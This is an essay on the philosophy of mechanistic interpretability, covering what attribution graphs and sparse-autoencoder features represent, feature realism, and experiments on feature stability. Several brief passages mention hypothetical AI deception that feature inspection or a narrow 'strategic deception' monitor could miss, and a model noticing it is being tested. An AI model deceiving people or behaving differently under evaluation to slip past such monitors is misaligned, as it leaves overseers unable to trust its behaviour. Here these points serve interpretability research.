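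*The turn of the valve* concentrates on physical models, but the same steps apply to an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues settled what the Dallas graph denotes by saying which network and prompt it was about. The graph exemplifies a pattern of influence, showing which groups of entries affect which others and how strongly. It has this pattern because the local replacement model does, with attention held fixed and error terms covering what the replacement fails to reproduce. Researchers need a key to translate the pattern into properties that they then impute to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

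The choice of key makes a large difference:

| What the graph shows | What a cautious key turns it into | What a reader might assume |
|---|---|---|
| A strong arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" | On this prompt, suppressing the Dallas directions should weaken the Texas directions | The network always gets to Texas from Dallas |
| No arrow between two nodes | The method found little direct influence, with attention held fixed | Neither node affects the other |
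| An arrow from an error term | Something that the transcoder missed contributes here | The contribution is unimportant |

Ameisen and colleagues supply much of this key when they describe their method, its limits and their tests, but the drawing doesn't contain it. Someone who sees only the drawing has to supply their own, and the obvious choice, that every arrow is a step the network takes, is too strong.

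Experiments can show how strong a key should be. Ameisen and colleagues' checks on the original network support a key that turns larger influences into larger expected effects, with exceptions. In their addition example, a cautious key correctly predicts that suppressing certain number features will change the last digit of the answer, but a stronger key that also predicts the new digit is sometimes wrong.

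Sartori reports that Frigg and Nguyen distinguish two kinds of correctness, which helps to classify such mistakes. Derivational correctness means reading the representation properly, and factual correctness means that the target has the properties attributed to it. Anyone who takes a missing arrow to mean "no effect" has misread the graph, which is a derivational error. The wrong prediction about the last digit followed from a reasonable reading, and researchers could discover this factual error only by testing the network.

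### Networks as models of the world

Philosophers have also used these accounts to ask whether deep networks represent the phenomena that scientists train them to predict. In that dispute, the network is the model and its target is something like a disease or a protein, whereas the target of an interpretability claim is the network itself.

Sullivan (2023), in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares networks with highly idealised toy models. Schelling's grid is very unlike a city, but with the right key it supports the conclusion that cities are prone to segregation if residents have even a weak preference about their neighbours. Sullivan's main example is a classifier that Esteva and colleagues trained to detect melanoma. It takes in each photograph as a 299-by-299 grid of colour values, which looks nothing like a mole. Sullivan thinks it can still represent moles, just as a colour-inverted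 photograph of Barack Obama still represents him to anyone who knows how to reverse the inversion.

Learning about melanoma from this network takes two translations. An interpretability method turns the network's weights into features that people understand, such as differences in pigmentation. A further key turns those features into a claim about skin, for example that such differences may indicate melanoma. Sullivan accepts that the right key for a particular network may be unknown, and that networks often provide only an account of how a phenomenon could work.

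In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) agrees that networks represent their targets, because their inputs and outputs stand for properties of the world. But Duede finds no good reason to believe that a network's inner units each have their own meaning, as nearly every variable in a simple regression does, such as height or weight. For example, a network that recognises eagles might rely on the blurry backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. Duede therefore considers networks to be, at most, highly idealised models.

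Duede wrote in March 2023, before most of the work on SAEs. Interventions like the Sacramento swap now provide better evidence that particular directions carry particular information. Duede could accept this, since he separates a state's role in producing behaviour from the claim that a network's parts correspond to parts of the world.

Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, is more sceptical about generic networks, which are standard designs that researchers apply to a scientific problem while assuming little about it. People who use such a network take its prediction without interpreting its parts, so they never meet the requirement of characterization. Kieval worries that without this requirement, almost any inference from one thing to another would count as representation.

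Theory can help if researchers build it into the network's design. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has a design that makes its estimated distances between amino acids respect the triangle inequality:

$$d(A,C) \leq d(A,B) + d(B,C).$$

Distances in real proteins obey this rule. Kieval argues that such constraints give researchers some reason to expect the network to learn real structure, even if they can't interpret what it has learned. He calls this indirect characterization.

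Kieval doesn't think interpretability methods can fill the gap for generic networks. These methods aim to show that a network uses certain information to make its predictions. This explains the network, but people may still have no usable explanation of the phenomenon.

### What carries over to explanations of networks

Interpretability claims are meant to be about the network, so Kieval's point about interpretability methods doesn't count against them. If a circuit analysis found that the eagle classifier relied on blurry backgrounds, it could be an excellent explanation of the classifier even though the classifier would be a poor model of eagles. Duede's doubts don't directly apply to interpretability claims either, because whether a network's units correspond to parts of an eagle is a separate question from whether a graph's nodes correspond to parts of the network.

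Sullivan's defence of idealised models does transfer. Sullivan describes interpretability methods as idealised models, so with the right key, a replacement model can differ from the original in many ways and still support true conclusions. It can also mislead people if its simplifications distort something that matters. Duede's complaint about heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, transfers as well. A heatmap that highlights an eagle's beak doesn't establish that the network has learned the concept of a beak, and it may miss units whose inactivity matters.

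Kieval's argument about design also applies when the target is a neural network. Researchers should ask what knowledge of the network supports the design of its replacement. Keeping the original model's attention layers builds in a known part of the network, but requiring sparse features along fixed directions builds in a hypothesis about the network that is still disputed.

### A false explanation that works

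In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez defends explanations of networks that are strictly false. Researchers in explainable AI often explain a complicated model with a simple one that gives similar answers, such as a short decision tree. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that such explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model. This is too strong as a claim about explanations in general, since a description can leave out almost everything and still be true, but it is more plausible for a small tree that has to imitate a large network on every input. Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin and judges these models by whether people can use them to predict, repair or otherwise deal with the original.

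Suppose a network has memorised answers for 1,000 cities, and somebody explains it as following a two-step rule that finds the city's state and then the state's capital. The rule gives the same answer as the network for 950 of the cities. The explanation is wrong about how the network works, but it is useful to anyone who only needs to predict the answers.

On Suárez's account, this explanation represents the network because people can draw specific inferences from it. On Khalifa and colleagues' account, people are entitled to draw conclusions about the network's answers but not about its steps. In DEKI's terms, a key that carries over only the rule's answers gives mostly true results, while a key that also carries over the rule's steps gives false ones. An engineer who used the second key might try to make the network say "Sacramento" by overwriting its record of the state, but would find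 no such record.

The other accounts can describe this case too. The rule resembles the network in its answers but not in its mechanism, and the sentence "the rule gives the network's answer for 95% of these cities" is true. But use-based accounts also require whoever offers the rule to say what other people can safely do with it.

### Why some explanations succeed

These accounts may seem to leave out the most important part, which is accuracy. The diagram with a Texas step led researchers to predict "Sacramento" correctly, and one with an Oklahoma step probably would not have. A natural explanation is that the Texas diagram matches the network or is a true claim about it. If so, the diagram is useful because it is accurate, and use alone can't explain how it represents the network.

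Khalifa and colleagues reply that justified practice explains a model's capacity to support inferences. In their view, once researchers have interpreted the model's parts, taken measurements, derived a result and ruled out defeaters, saying that the model is also similar to its target adds nothing. They think their account improves on Suárez's, which takes that capacity as given.

This reply justifies the researchers' expectation of "Sacramento", but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave that answer. Khalifa and colleagues could say that a fact about the network explains it, namely that the later layers use the direction the researchers changed. That works for a single prediction. But if one diagram correctly predicted the results of twenty new interventions, the best explanation would be that its arrows matched the network's causal structure in the relevant respects. So use-based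 accounts need some appeal to similarity or truth to explain repeated success, even if they don't need it to define representation.

### What a use-based account asks for

An attribution graph with a million correct arrows could satisfy both the similarity account and the hypothesis account even if nobody could learn anything from it. Under a use-based account, we would also have to ask who the graph is for, which questions it can help them answer, what key they should use to interpret it, and whether they can draw correct conclusions from it.

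The last of these is a question about people that researchers can test. Páez describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on a system that gave advice. Participants who saw the rules behind the advice got better at identifying the decisive factor in a situation, but not at predicting the advice in new situations. Those who saw only counterfactuals, which describe how a different input would have changed the advice, improved at neither. Páez also cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included user studies.

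A similar test for attribution graphs would give one group a prompt and its graph, give another only the prompt, and ask both to predict the results of interventions they had not seen. Lindsey and colleagues relied on their own judgement to estimate how often their graphs gave satisfying insight. This test would measure how much the graphs help other people.

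## What would make a feature label name something real

An attribution graph could help people predict what a network does even if its features were only a convenient way to organise the numbers. Whether the features are more than that depends on what makes a feature real.

People who call the Texas feature real are claiming that it is one of the network's working parts, and usually also that "Texas" is the right word for what it does. The direction's existence is not enough to support either claim, because any direction, even one chosen at random, can be written down as several thousand numbers. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, points out that activation space is continuous, so there is always another direction between any two features. Nobody expects the one halfway between a feature for salt and a feature for air conditioning to mean anything.

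*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles because researchers have to posit features to make sense of the numbers in a network. Researchers can read all of those numbers, whereas nobody can see an electron, which is partly why physicists argue about realism.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The strongest form of realism is that a network's computation consists entirely of features, each with one meaning that people can understand. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, named this the strong feature hypothesis in a 2024 critique. If it were true, a long enough list of features would describe a network completely, and developers could check the network's safety by going through the list.

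Smith separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that the network uses linear directions to represent everything it computes with. The second is that each direction has a single meaning, which people can understand without looking at the rest of the network.

Either claim could be true without the other. A network might store a counter along a direction, like the counter a computer program keeps when it repeats a step ten times. The counter would have a precise function but wouldn't stand for any property of the text. A network could also arrange the days of the week around a circle. Each day would have a clear meaning, but the circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction would represent the day.

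The case for strong realism rests on the success of SAEs. Their training loss contains no human concepts, yet many of the directions they find are easy to label, and some change the output as their labels suggest. This would be surprising if networks weren't built from features. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) also treat features as real. They hold that a model gains conceptual understanding when it forms directions that connect diverse manifestations of the same thing, but this doesn't require features to make up the whole computation.

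Smith replies that the successes only support a weaker claim, that networks represent many things as directions. Finding a thousand clear features doesn't show that the network contains nothing else. Accurate reconstruction isn't enough either. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many of the strips would be duplicates, and someone could rebuild many different words from them, but the strips would have nothing to do with what the words mean. Grindrod does accept that the interpretability of so many SAE features counts in their favour.

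Smith also doubts that the world divides into simple concepts for features to match. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of breeds, and it isn't clear whether a network should have a direction for dogs or for each breed. Even a clear label can leave the explanation unfinished. If a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature", we still don't know whether it detects Arabic letters or has learned some grammar.

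A more serious problem is that a system can behave as though it knows something without storing it anywhere. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrates it with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. AlphaZero might prefer one move to another because it has searched 200 moves ahead, and no internal state needs to record the reason. Bacteria also behave as if they had the goal of leaving many descendants, but they don't represent that goal. If a language model's tendency to deceive were like this, someone could inspect every feature without finding it.

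In a later review, Smith regrets not having been more confident and says a better title would have stated that the hypothesis is wrong. Smith now thinks a regress defeats any version in which every feature has one meaning, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This argument seems less decisive than the chess example. A defender can say that features don't need to understand anything, because the rest of understanding happens in the layers that respond to them. The regress refutes only the idea that understanding a concept consists entirely of having a feature for it.

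The review describes a more defensible position, that directions are the main format of the network's computation but may not have meanings people can understand. Smith remains sceptical of that too, and reports that far fewer people hold the strong hypothesis than once did.

### What people can manipulate

A realist could defend features one at a time, without claiming that they make up the whole network. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that scientists should believe electrons are real because they can use them. His example was an experiment in which physicists looking for another particle, the free quark, sprayed electrons and positrons onto a small metal ball to change its charge.

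By the same reasoning, a direction is real if researchers can reliably use it to produce effects, as in the Sacramento swap. Grindrod argues more modestly that successful steering suggests the feature has a causal role, while conceding that steering is artificial because it usually pushes a feature beyond its normal range.

Steering is often fragile in practice, but suppose that it worked every time. The direction might still be one that the network never uses, as in the invented case of the Dallas and Oakland prompts. More generally, suppose a later layer computes a score for "Austin" as $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. Let $d$ be a direction of length one. Pushing the activation a distance $\alpha$ along $d$ changes the score by

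$$\alpha\,(w \cdot d),$$

whereas the direction's contribution when nobody intervenes is

$$(h \cdot d)\,(w \cdot d).$$

If $w \cdot d$ is 2, steering by 3 along $d$ raises the score by 6 on every prompt. But if $h \cdot d$ is 0 on every ordinary input, the direction normally contributes nothing to the score. Steering measures how sensitive the later layer is to a direction. For the network to use the direction, ordinary activations also have to vary along it.

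Hacking's premise passes this test, but it supports less than a feature realist needs. The later layer really is sensitive to $d$, and steering the network along $d$ exploits that sensitivity. But successful steering doesn't show that the network uses $d$ in its own computation when no one is intervening.

Researchers could also ask for evidence that holding $h \cdot d$ at its average value changes the network's answers. This test would rule out the unused direction, but redundant features could fail it too. Hacking's example sets a higher standard than producing an effect, because the physicists knew enough about electrons to use them as tools for studying something else.

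A direction could pass all of these tests and still have the wrong label. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond makes this point about neuroscience. Some philosophers think the debate over representations should be over because scientists have observed and manipulated them. Richmond answers that manipulating something confirms that it exists, not that it has the property people have in mind when they name it. Stubbing your toe on a tree is good evidence that something is there, but it doesn't show that trees form a well-defined biological category, and biologists tend to think they don't. The coffin feature likewise affected the output but had the wrong label.

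### Real patterns

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail. The description can contain errors, as long as it helps people make better predictions.

The invented coffee feature shows how this works for labels. It is active on 80 of 1,000 passages. Recording which ones, with no label to help, takes about $1000\,H(0.08) = 402$ bits, where

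$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A reader can work out which passages fit a label, so the record only needs the information the label doesn't provide. The feature is active on 60 of the 200 passages about coffee and 20 of the other 800, so the record needs $200\,H(0.3) + 800\,H(0.025) = 311$ bits. The revised label, "hot drinks in cafés", fits 90 passages, including all 80 that activate the feature, so the record needs only $90\,H(80/90) = 45$ bits. Writing the label itself takes about 5 bits per character.

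| Description | Bits for the label | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0 | 402 | 402 |
| "coffee" | 30 | 311 | 341 |
| "hot drinks in cafés" | 95 | 45 | 140 |

Both labels give a shorter description than the plain list, so both pick out a real pattern, but the pattern "coffee" picks out is weak. Grading labels this way fits the evidence on them better than classing each as real or unreal. However, the calculation covers only when the feature is active. A claim about what the network does with the feature would also have to compress the results of interventions.

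Two descriptions can also be equally accurate and equally short. Suppose an image network is given pictures of a red or blue circle or square, and each activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. One dictionary has the entries "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and uses two of them for each picture. Another has "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square", and uses one. Both have four entries and reconstruct every activation perfectly. Both also need two bits to identify a picture, since the first uses one bit for colour and one for shape, and the second uses $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits for the combination.

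Swaps don't separate them either. Replacing "red" with "blue" in the first dictionary changes the activation by exactly as much as replacing "red square" with "blue square" in the second:

$$(\text{blue} + \text{square}) - (\text{red} + \text{square}) = \text{blue} - \text{red}.$$

An SAE's sparsity penalty would still favour the second dictionary, which has the combined entries. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length one, the first dictionary's two active entries have a total strength of 2, while the second dictionary's single entry needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. But the penalty is part of how researchers train SAEs, and it gives no reason to think the network uses "red square" rather than "red" and "square".

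Dennett accepted that two people can find different patterns in the same data and both predict well, and that there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. On this view, "red" and "red square" can both name something real, and there may be no answer to which one the network really has.

Two dictionaries that describe one set of inputs equally well may differ on a wider one, though. If the inputs also include green shapes, the dictionary with separate entries for colours and shapes needs five entries, and the one with an entry for each combination needs six. With ten colours and ten shapes, they need 20 and 100. Separate entries then give a much shorter description, and they also cover a green square that was missing from the sample. So researchers should compare two descriptions on a wider range of inputs before concluding that they are equally good.

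Linguists and philosophers recently debated whether the idea of real patterns applies to language models. Futrell and Mahowald had argued that grammatical structures are real patterns in both human minds and language models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) answers their critics, including the philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman, who questioned whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, and whether the account reverses the usual order of simple and complex levels. In the Game of Life, a standard example of real patterns, cells on a grid follow a few simple rules and produce complicated moving shapes, so the simple level is at the bottom. In language, the simple level is the theory on top, and the brain or network beneath it is messy.

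Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are a better comparison. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably no particular state in the brain corresponds to this belief. But attributing beliefs to people is still a good way to predict what they will do. A pattern can therefore be real without matching any single mechanism.

This reply supports claims about grammar better than it supports feature labels. If "the model expects a plural verb" can describe a real pattern without matching any particular state, then its success at predicting what the model does is not evidence that one direction is the plural feature. Showing that a feature inside the model is real requires separate evidence from showing that a pattern in its behavior is real.

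Another commentator, the philosopher Raphaël Millière, was sympathetic to the account but thought it underrated interpretability, which can test what algorithms a network has learned. Futrell and Mahowald are less sure that the answers will be clear-cut. They note that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there, as Sutter and colleagues showed, and expect people may have to accept "shades of gray". Dennett's standard allows for differences of degree, since a description can compress the data a little or a lot.

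### Labels as tools

Instrumentalists don't ask whether a feature label names something real. For them, "coffee feature" only has to help people predict or control the network to be a good label. This goes further than use-based accounts of representation, which say that an explanation is about a network because of how people use it, but allow that the explanation can also be true.

The view suits much of what people do with SAEs. Smith reports that SAEs remain useful for exploring and debugging models, as an approximation rather than a search for the network's true variables. Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are realists, accept that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. Someone who only needs to steer a model can use a rougher explanation than someone who must guarantee that the model is safe.

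But a tool can work for reasons that have little to do with its target. A lens flare in a photograph can help someone work out where the sun was, but the flare comes from the camera, and the same method would fail with a different lens. Likewise, a label might predict well only because of how an SAE divides up one set of texts. An instrumentalist can respond by testing the label more widely, but needs some idea of which changes are likely to make it fail. Knowing whether the label matches something in the network would help identify those changes.

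### Explanations already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that researchers can hope for more than useful tools because a trained network already contains explanations of its own behaviour. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The world has regularities, so people can describe it more briefly than by listing every observation. A pendulum's equation and starting position, for example, replace a long table of its positions.
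2. Training data come from the world and share those regularities.
3. A network that does well on new data must have learned some of them, since memorising the training data would not be enough.
4. The network's internal computations therefore contain a structured account of how it reaches its outputs, which researchers can try to extract.

They call this account the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it closely matches the network's intermediate activations at each layer, not just its outputs.

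The main premise, that networks that generalise contain compressible structure, is plausible, but it doesn't imply that people can understand that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. They also allow for "alien concepts", which a network relies on but people could never grasp, and say that interpretability depends on there being few important ones. They call the conjecture that there are few the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and offer no argument for it.

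Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a related objection in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, it should also be possible to make the model far smaller. This counts against short explanations of an entire network but is less of a problem for the Dallas diagram, which covers only one prompt and close variants of it.

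To show that researchers can find the ur-explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument for scientific realism. Realists argue that if our best theories were far from the truth, their success in predicting new results would be a miracle, so they are probably approximately true. Similarly, if an explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer, and the activations carry information that the network uses, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it did not match the network's own explanation.

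How remarkable it would be depends on how easily a false explanation could have succeeded. Suppose 1 in 100 candidate explanations is right, and a right one always passes the test. If 5% of the wrong ones also pass, the chance that a successful explanation is right is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%.$$

If only 0.1% of the wrong ones pass, the chance rises to 91%. Sutter and colleagues proved that every algorithm for the task can pass a test that allows unrestricted maps between algorithm and network, so passing that test would be unsurprising even for a wrong algorithm.

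Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that each network has a unique ur-explanation. The thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for tiny networks don't refute this, since a network could have one best explanation that current tests don't identify.

### Asking what talk of representation does

Williams and colleagues say that the open problems of interpretability include what a feature is and what determines the content of a model's representations. Richmond thinks that philosophers of neuroscience have been too quick to start with questions like these, and that they should first ask what scientists can do by talking about representation. In Richmond's account, these philosophers notice that scientists explain the brain by saying that it represents things, assume that such explanations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain, and try to define that property.

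Treating a mechanism as a representation of something lets researchers use that thing as a model of the mechanism. Someone who found a strange computer on a beach might think of its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates, and could then use logic to work out how the machine was wired. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, is a real example. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin that moves in a slot, in terms of the uneven motion of the moon. This gives them a model of how the part moves without first having to settle whether bronze can represent the moon.

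Richmond's proposal is easy to extend to artificial networks, though Richmond doesn't discuss them. Researchers who label a direction "Texas" borrow a piece of geography as a model of the network. Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the state's capital, so they know which directions to look for next and which swaps to try. The label is good if the borrowed structure matches the network's causal structure.

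This also changes how we should treat a dog feature that fires on a fox. Richmond discusses a similar case, in which a fake face triggers the brain's response to faces. Scientists should include that response in their model if it reveals how the brain recognises faces, but if it is an uninteresting deviation, they can call it a misrepresentation and leave it out.

Richmond holds that neuroscientists' explanations can make true claims about real causes in the brain, and that they succeed only if their causal models are accurate. The view is therefore not instrumentalist, but it drops the requirement to say what representation itself is. The drawback is that it doesn't give each state a unique content. Many things outside a system can model it well, and Richmond admits that, as a definition of representation, the account would imply that everyone's hippocampus represents everyone else's. This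 matters little to someone tracing a circuit, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model believes it is being tested or has merely noticed that a prompt looks artificial, unless those two possibilities predict different behaviour.

### Realism on the similarity and hypothesis accounts

Someone who holds any of these positions, realist about features or not, can think that explanations represent networks either by similarity or by hypothesis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, combine realism with a similarity standard, because they define faithfulness as a close match between two sets of activations. Another researcher could use the same replacement model the way Watson used his tin and cardboard, and claim only that it behaves like the network in certain respects.

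On the hypothesis account, a realist thinks "this direction stands for Texas" is true only if the network uses the direction to stand for Texas. A non-realist could accept the same sentence as a compact way to predict when the direction is active and what happens when someone changes it.

The coffin feature shows how much the requirements for a label differ. Suppose a circuit diagram includes the feature under its original label, "references to coffee", and someone uses the diagram only on café reviews, which never mention coffins.

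| Position | What the label has to do | Verdict on "references to coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, realist | Name a part of the model that matches a state with the same role in the network | It fails, because the matching state responds to "coff" |
| Similarity, non-realist | Help people read a model that behaves like the network in the stated respects | It passes for café reviews, and renaming the part would not change how well the model fits |
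| Hypothesis, realist | State what the network uses the direction for | It is false, even if nobody ever mentions a coffin |
| Hypothesis, non-realist | Support correct predictions within a stated range | It passes for café reviews and fails for funerals |

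## Experiments on whether features belong to the network or to the method

If a feature belongs to the network, researchers should still find it after changing the tool they used, and they shouldn't find it in a network that has learned nothing. The post *Are the features learned by the model the same* describes how an SAE could find a feature that doesn't belong to the network. Suppose developers train a language model on text that excludes Wikipedia, and someone then trains an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes it. The SAE may find a feature for Wikipedia's citation style because that feature helps compress the activations, even though the model never learned about Wikipedia.

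A mistake like this could matter for safety. An SAE trained on a model playing Civilization and Risk might find a "strategic deception" feature when the model uses a broader feature for power dynamics. Someone who monitored only the deception feature could miss deception outside those games.

### Training the dictionary again

An SAE's entries start as random directions, set by a number called a seed. The seed is unrelated to the network, so researchers can change it and check which features reappear.

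Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 entries, on the same activations from Pythia 160M. They paired the entries one to one to make the overall cosine similarity as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted an entry as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees) in both the encoder and the decoder.

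Only 42% of the entries were shared. SAEs with 131,000 entries on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. SAEs trained with the older penalty on total strength overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries for each activation.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of the features appeared in only one of them. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the curve that fitted it best levelled off above zero. If every SAE's features came from one fixed list, training more SAEs should eventually produce each feature a second time, and the share should fall to zero.

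A feature can have a good label and still not appear in another SAE. One entry, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. The entry paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. On average, entries that appeared in more SAEs had better labels, but many that appeared in only one also had good labels.

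A larger experiment was more encouraging for realists. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. For an entry with direction $d_i$ in one SAE, they calculated how often a similar direction appeared in the other 95:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \geq 0.7\Big].$$

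The average was about 0.75. Many entries reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The smaller dictionaries may partly explain why this average is so much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the networks were different too.

Removing the stable entries also damaged the reconstruction and the network's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable entries were active less often and tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for stable entries.

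As a group, the unstable entries covered a similar region of activation space in every SAE, even though their individual directions changed, so they weren't just noise. For example, one SAE could cover a plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could cover it with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can produce every point in the plane with non-negative strengths. But the closest directions from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no entry from one SAE would count as reappearing in the other. In this example, the plane belongs to the network, but the three directions used to cover it depend on the SAE.

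Researchers can also train SAEs to agree more. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a method that gives more similar dictionaries across seeds on Gemma 2 2B. It also reports that an earlier method, archetypal SAEs, had seemed stable only because the SAEs started from the same point. A shared starting point could make any method produce repeatable features, whatever the network was doing, so finding the same feature again is not enough to show that it is real.

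These results count against the hope that one SAE could list all of a network's features. They fit better with a limited realism, which holds that the stable features and the regions covered by the unstable ones belong to the network. A realist could reply that each SAE has room for only some of the network's features, so different SAEs find different ones. If so, larger dictionaries should overlap more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. This may be because larger dictionaries need longer training, so the finding doesn't refute the reply.

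### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of a dictionary can also change its features. One entry in a small SAE may correspond to several more specific entries in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a small SAE might have one entry for dogs where a larger one has separate entries for different breeds.

Splitting makes it hard to say which list of features is the network's own, though it isn't a serious problem for realism by itself, since dogs and poodles can both be real categories. Some researchers have trained a second SAE on the entries of the first, which broke them down into more specific features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that people can divide activation space into useful categories and keep dividing those further.

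Absorption is harder for a realist to accept. An SAE might have one entry for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general entry should be active on "lion" too, but it can stay inactive because the "lion" entry already encodes the initial L.

The sparsity penalty encourages this, for the same reason that it favours one "red square" entry over separate entries for "red" and "square". Suppose the network represents "lion" by adding a direction for words that start with L to a direction for lions. A single entry pointing along their sum needs less total strength than two separate ones, so the SAE can lower its penalty by building the first letter into the "lion" entry and leaving the general "starts with L" entry inactive.

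Absorption may also explain why the feature that was active on words beginning with "sta" was apparently inactive on "state". If so, the exception comes from how the SAE was trained and is no reason to think the network treats "state" differently. An inactive entry is also poor evidence that the network lacks the information, because another entry may be carrying it.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) states that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE doesn't solve the problem. Some newer designs arrange features in levels, so that a general feature can stay active alongside a specific one. A realist can hope that one of these designs will match the network better, but each assumes something about how the network organises concepts, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

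### Networks and dictionaries with random parts

As a control, researchers can train an SAE on a network whose weights are still random, to see how well the method scores when the network has learned nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues ran this control and, in several settings, got average label scores similar to those for trained networks.

Even a random network gives each word a characteristic activation, so an SAE can find an entry that is active on "coffee", and a language model can label it. The label correctly describes when the entry is active, but the network hasn't learned anything about coffee and doesn't use the entry to do a task. The entry may reflect patterns that were already in the text, or structure that the random weights added.

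Suppose 60% of the entries from a trained network get a high label score, and so do 50% of those from a random network. If someone mixes equal numbers of entries from both and picks one with a high score, the chance that it came from the trained network is

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.50} \approx 55\%.$$

Without the score, the chance was 50%. A label score is therefore evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds a random network's score.

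The other control keeps the trained network but randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another version, they fixed the encoder and trained the dictionary. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let the dictionary directions move only a little from their random starting points.

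They then replaced the network's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the network's predictions got. The versions with fixed parts did modestly worse than fully trained SAEs, but the soft-frozen version did about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better. In another test, they predicted a property of the text from the five most informative entries, and the versions with fixed parts did only 3–8% worse than fully trained SAEs.

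Among thousands of random entries, a few will probably track a given property fairly well, so this kind of test can't show that training found special directions. The two controls also rule out different claims. If a random network scores well, a good score can't show that a trained network learned the feature. The network may have learned something even if a random dictionary scores well, but the score then can't show that the SAE found the right direction.

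Both results support treating labels as tools, because a label can predict an entry's activity without naming anything the network learned. But they concern average scores, and a realist can point to individual features that would be surprising in a random network. The well-behaved coffee feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. We wouldn't expect a network with random weights to give those words similar activations. The Sacramento swap is stronger evidence, because a random network can't name state capitals. It is unclear how many of an SAE's entries are like these.

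### Entries that are active almost everywhere

SAE entries are supposed to be rarely active, but some are active on a large share of all tokens. These frequently active entries are hard to label and look like mistakes in training. Ronge and colleagues' climate change feature is one example.

To find out where such entries come from, researchers removed the region of activation space they covered and trained new SAEs on what was left. If the entries were just a by-product of training, the new SAEs should have contained similar ones. They contained far fewer, which suggests that such entries reflect something in the network's own activations.

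Many of these entries had recognisable functions. Some tracked a token's position in the text, some were linked to parts of speech, and others affected the network's confidence in its next-token prediction or promoted words beginning with a particular letter. A network needs information like this nearly all the time, so it makes sense that these entries are almost always active.

Many also came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it needs two entries to represent both ends of a scale, such as whether a token comes early or late in a text. The network may have one real direction that the SAE splits into two entries, in which case counting them as two features would be a mistake.

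This is some of the better evidence for realism, because researchers had a plausible reason to dismiss the entries and the experiment contradicted it. It gives little support to the strong feature hypothesis, though, because an entry that helps control how certain the network is may not stand for any property of the text. It also doesn't support the original labels. The climate entry may do something important for the network, but it can't be a climate change detector if it is active on almost every token.

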